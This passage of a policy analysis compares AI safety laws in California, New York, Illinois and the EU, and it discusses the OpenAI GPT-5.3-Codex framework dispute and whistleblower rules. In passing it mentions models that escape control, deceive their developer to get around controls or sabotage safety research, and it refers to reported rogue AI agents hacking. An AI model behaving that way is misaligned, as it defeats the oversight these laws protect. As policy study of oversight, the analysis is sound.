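By the time it releases a new model, the developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside involvement. It can include this summary in a system card. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a crime or cyberattack unsupervised, or escapes control.

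SB 53 counts a model as deployed once the developer gives it to any third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. This definition would settle some disputes about late documents. Google could not have defended the missing Gemini 2.5 Pro card by calling the model a preview, if it was above the computing limit. Anthropic may have owed a report on Claude Mythos Preview when the first partners received the model, unless they were mainly evaluating it.

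A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could arguably loosen a rule, release a model the same day and explain the change a month later.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It does not expressly require developers to correct a published assessment that turns out to be wrong. Anthropic closed the gap in its biological-weapons filters in April 2026 but did not revise its February risk rating until August. The February statement was probably exempt when Anthropic made it. It is untested whether leaving it in place after April would count as making a misleading statement.

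Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. A fine of that size would hardly sway a developer that stood to lose $50 million in sales from a delay, as in the earlier invented example.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a rewritten version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewritten text, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows California's law closely, but it requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write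 further rules, including new reporting requirements.

Illinois' SB 315 adds a yearly audit by an outside firm. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, California and New York have no equivalent. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and commission the audit start a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's transparency rules, which include following its own framework. The auditor must also describe any material deviation and the reason for it, and assess whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority.

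The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The state also receives the redacted copy.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the polluting factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. Illinois doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's work, so a lenient auditor could still attract customers.

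New York and Illinois require large developers to file a statement of their owners, addresses and contacts, and can fine them $1,000 for each day they fail to correct false information in it. Neither state has an equivalent fine for an outdated risk rating.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American limit. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out detailed procedures for meeting these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must find another way to show that it complies with the Act.

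A developer that signs the code writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In the report, the developer must explain why the risk is acceptable, which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning, and how it decided to go ahead. OpenAI's promises about its own Model Reports follow these terms closely. An executive who overruled the reviewers would still have to defend the release in writing, though the code doesn't expressly require the report to include the reviewers' advice.

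The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that the justification has been materially undermined. It must generally update the report at least every six months for its most capable models. Anthropic's discovery of the gap in its biological-weapons filters seems to require an update.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, 3% is $600 million, which is 600 times California's limit for one violation.

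| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same limits as California | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
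| What they must record | Framework, report at each release, risks of internal use | The same, with a more detailed framework | The same as California, plus a yearly audit | Framework and Model Report |
| When they must correct an assessment | No express duty | No express duty | No express duty | When its justification is materially undermined |
| Who may see the records | Public: framework and release reports. State: summaries on internal use | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report for the public | AI Office; the public gets summaries where needed to assess or reduce risk |
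| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |

Leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a "statement of principles" that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". The Associated Press reported that it also covers an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is a voluntary agreement rather than a law, and no authority can fine a company for breaking it. A signatory that falsely claimed to be keeping its commitments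 might still violate California's ban on misleading statements about risk management.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High for hacking ability. The company wasn't certain the model deserved the rating, but the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. OpenAI announced in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it was "activating the associated safeguards".

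The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI lacked adequate safeguards, required by its Preparedness Framework, in case a model deceives its developer or sabotages safety research. According to the group, OpenAI had therefore broken its framework and, in doing so, SB 53. Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) reports the allegation and OpenAI's response.

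OpenAI responded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It acknowledged in the system card that readers could think a High rating for hacking required these safeguards for any internal deployment. It said it had meant to require them only when High hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believes that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, and says its Safety Advisory Group agreed.

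The Midas Project thinks the High rating was enough. It adds that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work. It also says OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

The system card has evidence for both sides on autonomy. The model solved none of the challenges in one outside test of long, multi-stage attacks. But OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Elsewhere in the card, it wrote that the model's hacking results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". American government testers saw the model still making progress after tens of hours of analysis.

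OpenAI also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use ran after the fact and could not prevent harm in the way a Safeguards Report on internal deployment would require. The dispute therefore depends almost entirely on what the framework meant. If the High rating alone triggered the rule, OpenAI probably broke it.

The Midas Project's reading is better. OpenAI conceded that its words could be read that way, and it published its narrower interpretation on the day of the release. A company that notices an ambiguity shortly before a launch can follow the stricter meaning until it has revised the text. However, the missing safeguards concerned OpenAI's own use of the model more than its sale to customers, and the company disclosed its interpretation.

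That disclosure makes it hard to call the system card misleading. It helps less against the charge of not following the framework, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements. An honest misreading could still reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

The Safety Advisory Group had found the safeguards against misuse sufficient and supported OpenAI's view on autonomy. The release therefore seems to have matched the internal advice, even if it broke the published rule. A researcher who compared only the advice and the decision would record agreement.

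### California's investigation and lawsuit

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation of GPT-5.3-Codex. The steps California has announced since then focus on the break-in at Hugging Face.

In August 2026, California announced a formal investigation of that incident. At the end of September, it subpoenaed OpenAI for information about cybersecurity incidents and risks, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The subpoena is not a finding that OpenAI broke the law. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information and had strengthened its safeguards.

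California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The newspaper describes claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. It is unclear whether the complaint also relies on SB 53. No court has yet tested the allegations.

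SB 53 may be poorly suited to incidents like the break-in. The break-in did not trigger the law's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but most definitions of the term require death, injury or catastrophic harm. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that exposes another company's data may not meet any of these definitions.

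In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. OpenAI had not supported the law until after the governor signed it. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. That may be one of OpenAI's motives, but the gap in the law exists either way.

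Florida's attorney general has asked a court to temporarily bar OpenAI from further frontier-model work unless an outside party oversees it, and to impose other conditions, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

### Do these laws reward vague promises?

Suppose one developer promises to halt if a model scores above 60 on a hacking test, while another promises to "consider appropriate measures". If both release a model that scores 65, only the first has clearly broken its framework. A company's lawyers could reasonably advise it to copy the vaguer promise. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* objects that developers are "writing the (largely inadequate) standards they're graded against".

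Defenders of the laws can point out that they specify subjects a framework must cover. A company that left out thresholds altogether would violate the law by failing to publish a compliant framework. New York's demand for detail should make evasive answers riskier, and its new office can add reporting requirements. In all three states, a company that replaces a clear rule with a vague one must publish a justification, so critics can see the change and respond.

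These replies are only partly convincing. The states can make a developer write about thresholds, but none of the three laws sets a minimum standard for them. The Illinois auditor may recommend improvements in how the company ensures compliance, but a company with an undemanding framework could pass the audit easily. The European approach addresses the problem more directly, because the developer must justify its judgment that the risk is acceptable and a regulator can question that justification.

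The states could also have courts interpret unclear safety promises in the strictest reasonable way. Developers would then have a reason to write clearly, and OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex would be much weaker. But some companies would respond by promising less.

### Protection for employees who report a breach

Under SB 53, skipping a review that the framework requires is a violation, and California protects certain employees who report it.

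The whistleblower protection covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, federal authorities, their superiors or colleagues with authority to investigate, but the provision does not mention journalists. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee who objects to an override that the framework allows would have to rely on the second ground, and such a danger is harder to show than a missing review.

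Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. Officers and directors do not receive reports that accuse them of wrongdoing. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. An employee who wins the case can recover legal fees.

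Illinois has similar protections but leaves out the special burden of proof and the provision on fees. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section. Other employees, such as a product engineer who notices a skipped review, must rely on each state's general whistleblower law.

### Which records would become public

The Illinois audits are the most promising source of data on bypasses. Auditors who find that a company skipped a required review should report it as a material deviation, and the public would get a redacted version of the report. After a few years, researchers could count each developer's deviations, but not the overrides that its framework allows.

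All three states require release reports, which will make it easier to check whether a developer published its assessment on time. The reports do not have to include what the reviewers recommended. They also do not cover models that a company never releases, which leaves the main gap in the public data.

State officials will learn more about those models because large developers must send them summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California, the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services. All three states exempt the summaries from public-records requests. This is partly justified because a description of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker, but disclosing the number and dates of the assessments would rarely do so.

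From January 2027, California must publish yearly anonymised totals of critical incidents and of reports from protected employees. The figures could show whether employees use the new reporting channels, but not how often companies ignore warnings, because nobody has to report the total number of safety reviews.

Developers in the three states must keep any information they redact from published documents for five years, so a court or investigator may be able to obtain it later. The laws do not expressly require them to keep the reviewers' recommendation if it never appeared in such a document. To calculate an override rate, regulators would need each developer to report the date, the recommendation and the decision that followed for every review. None of the three laws requires this, although New York's new office might be able to require it by regulation.
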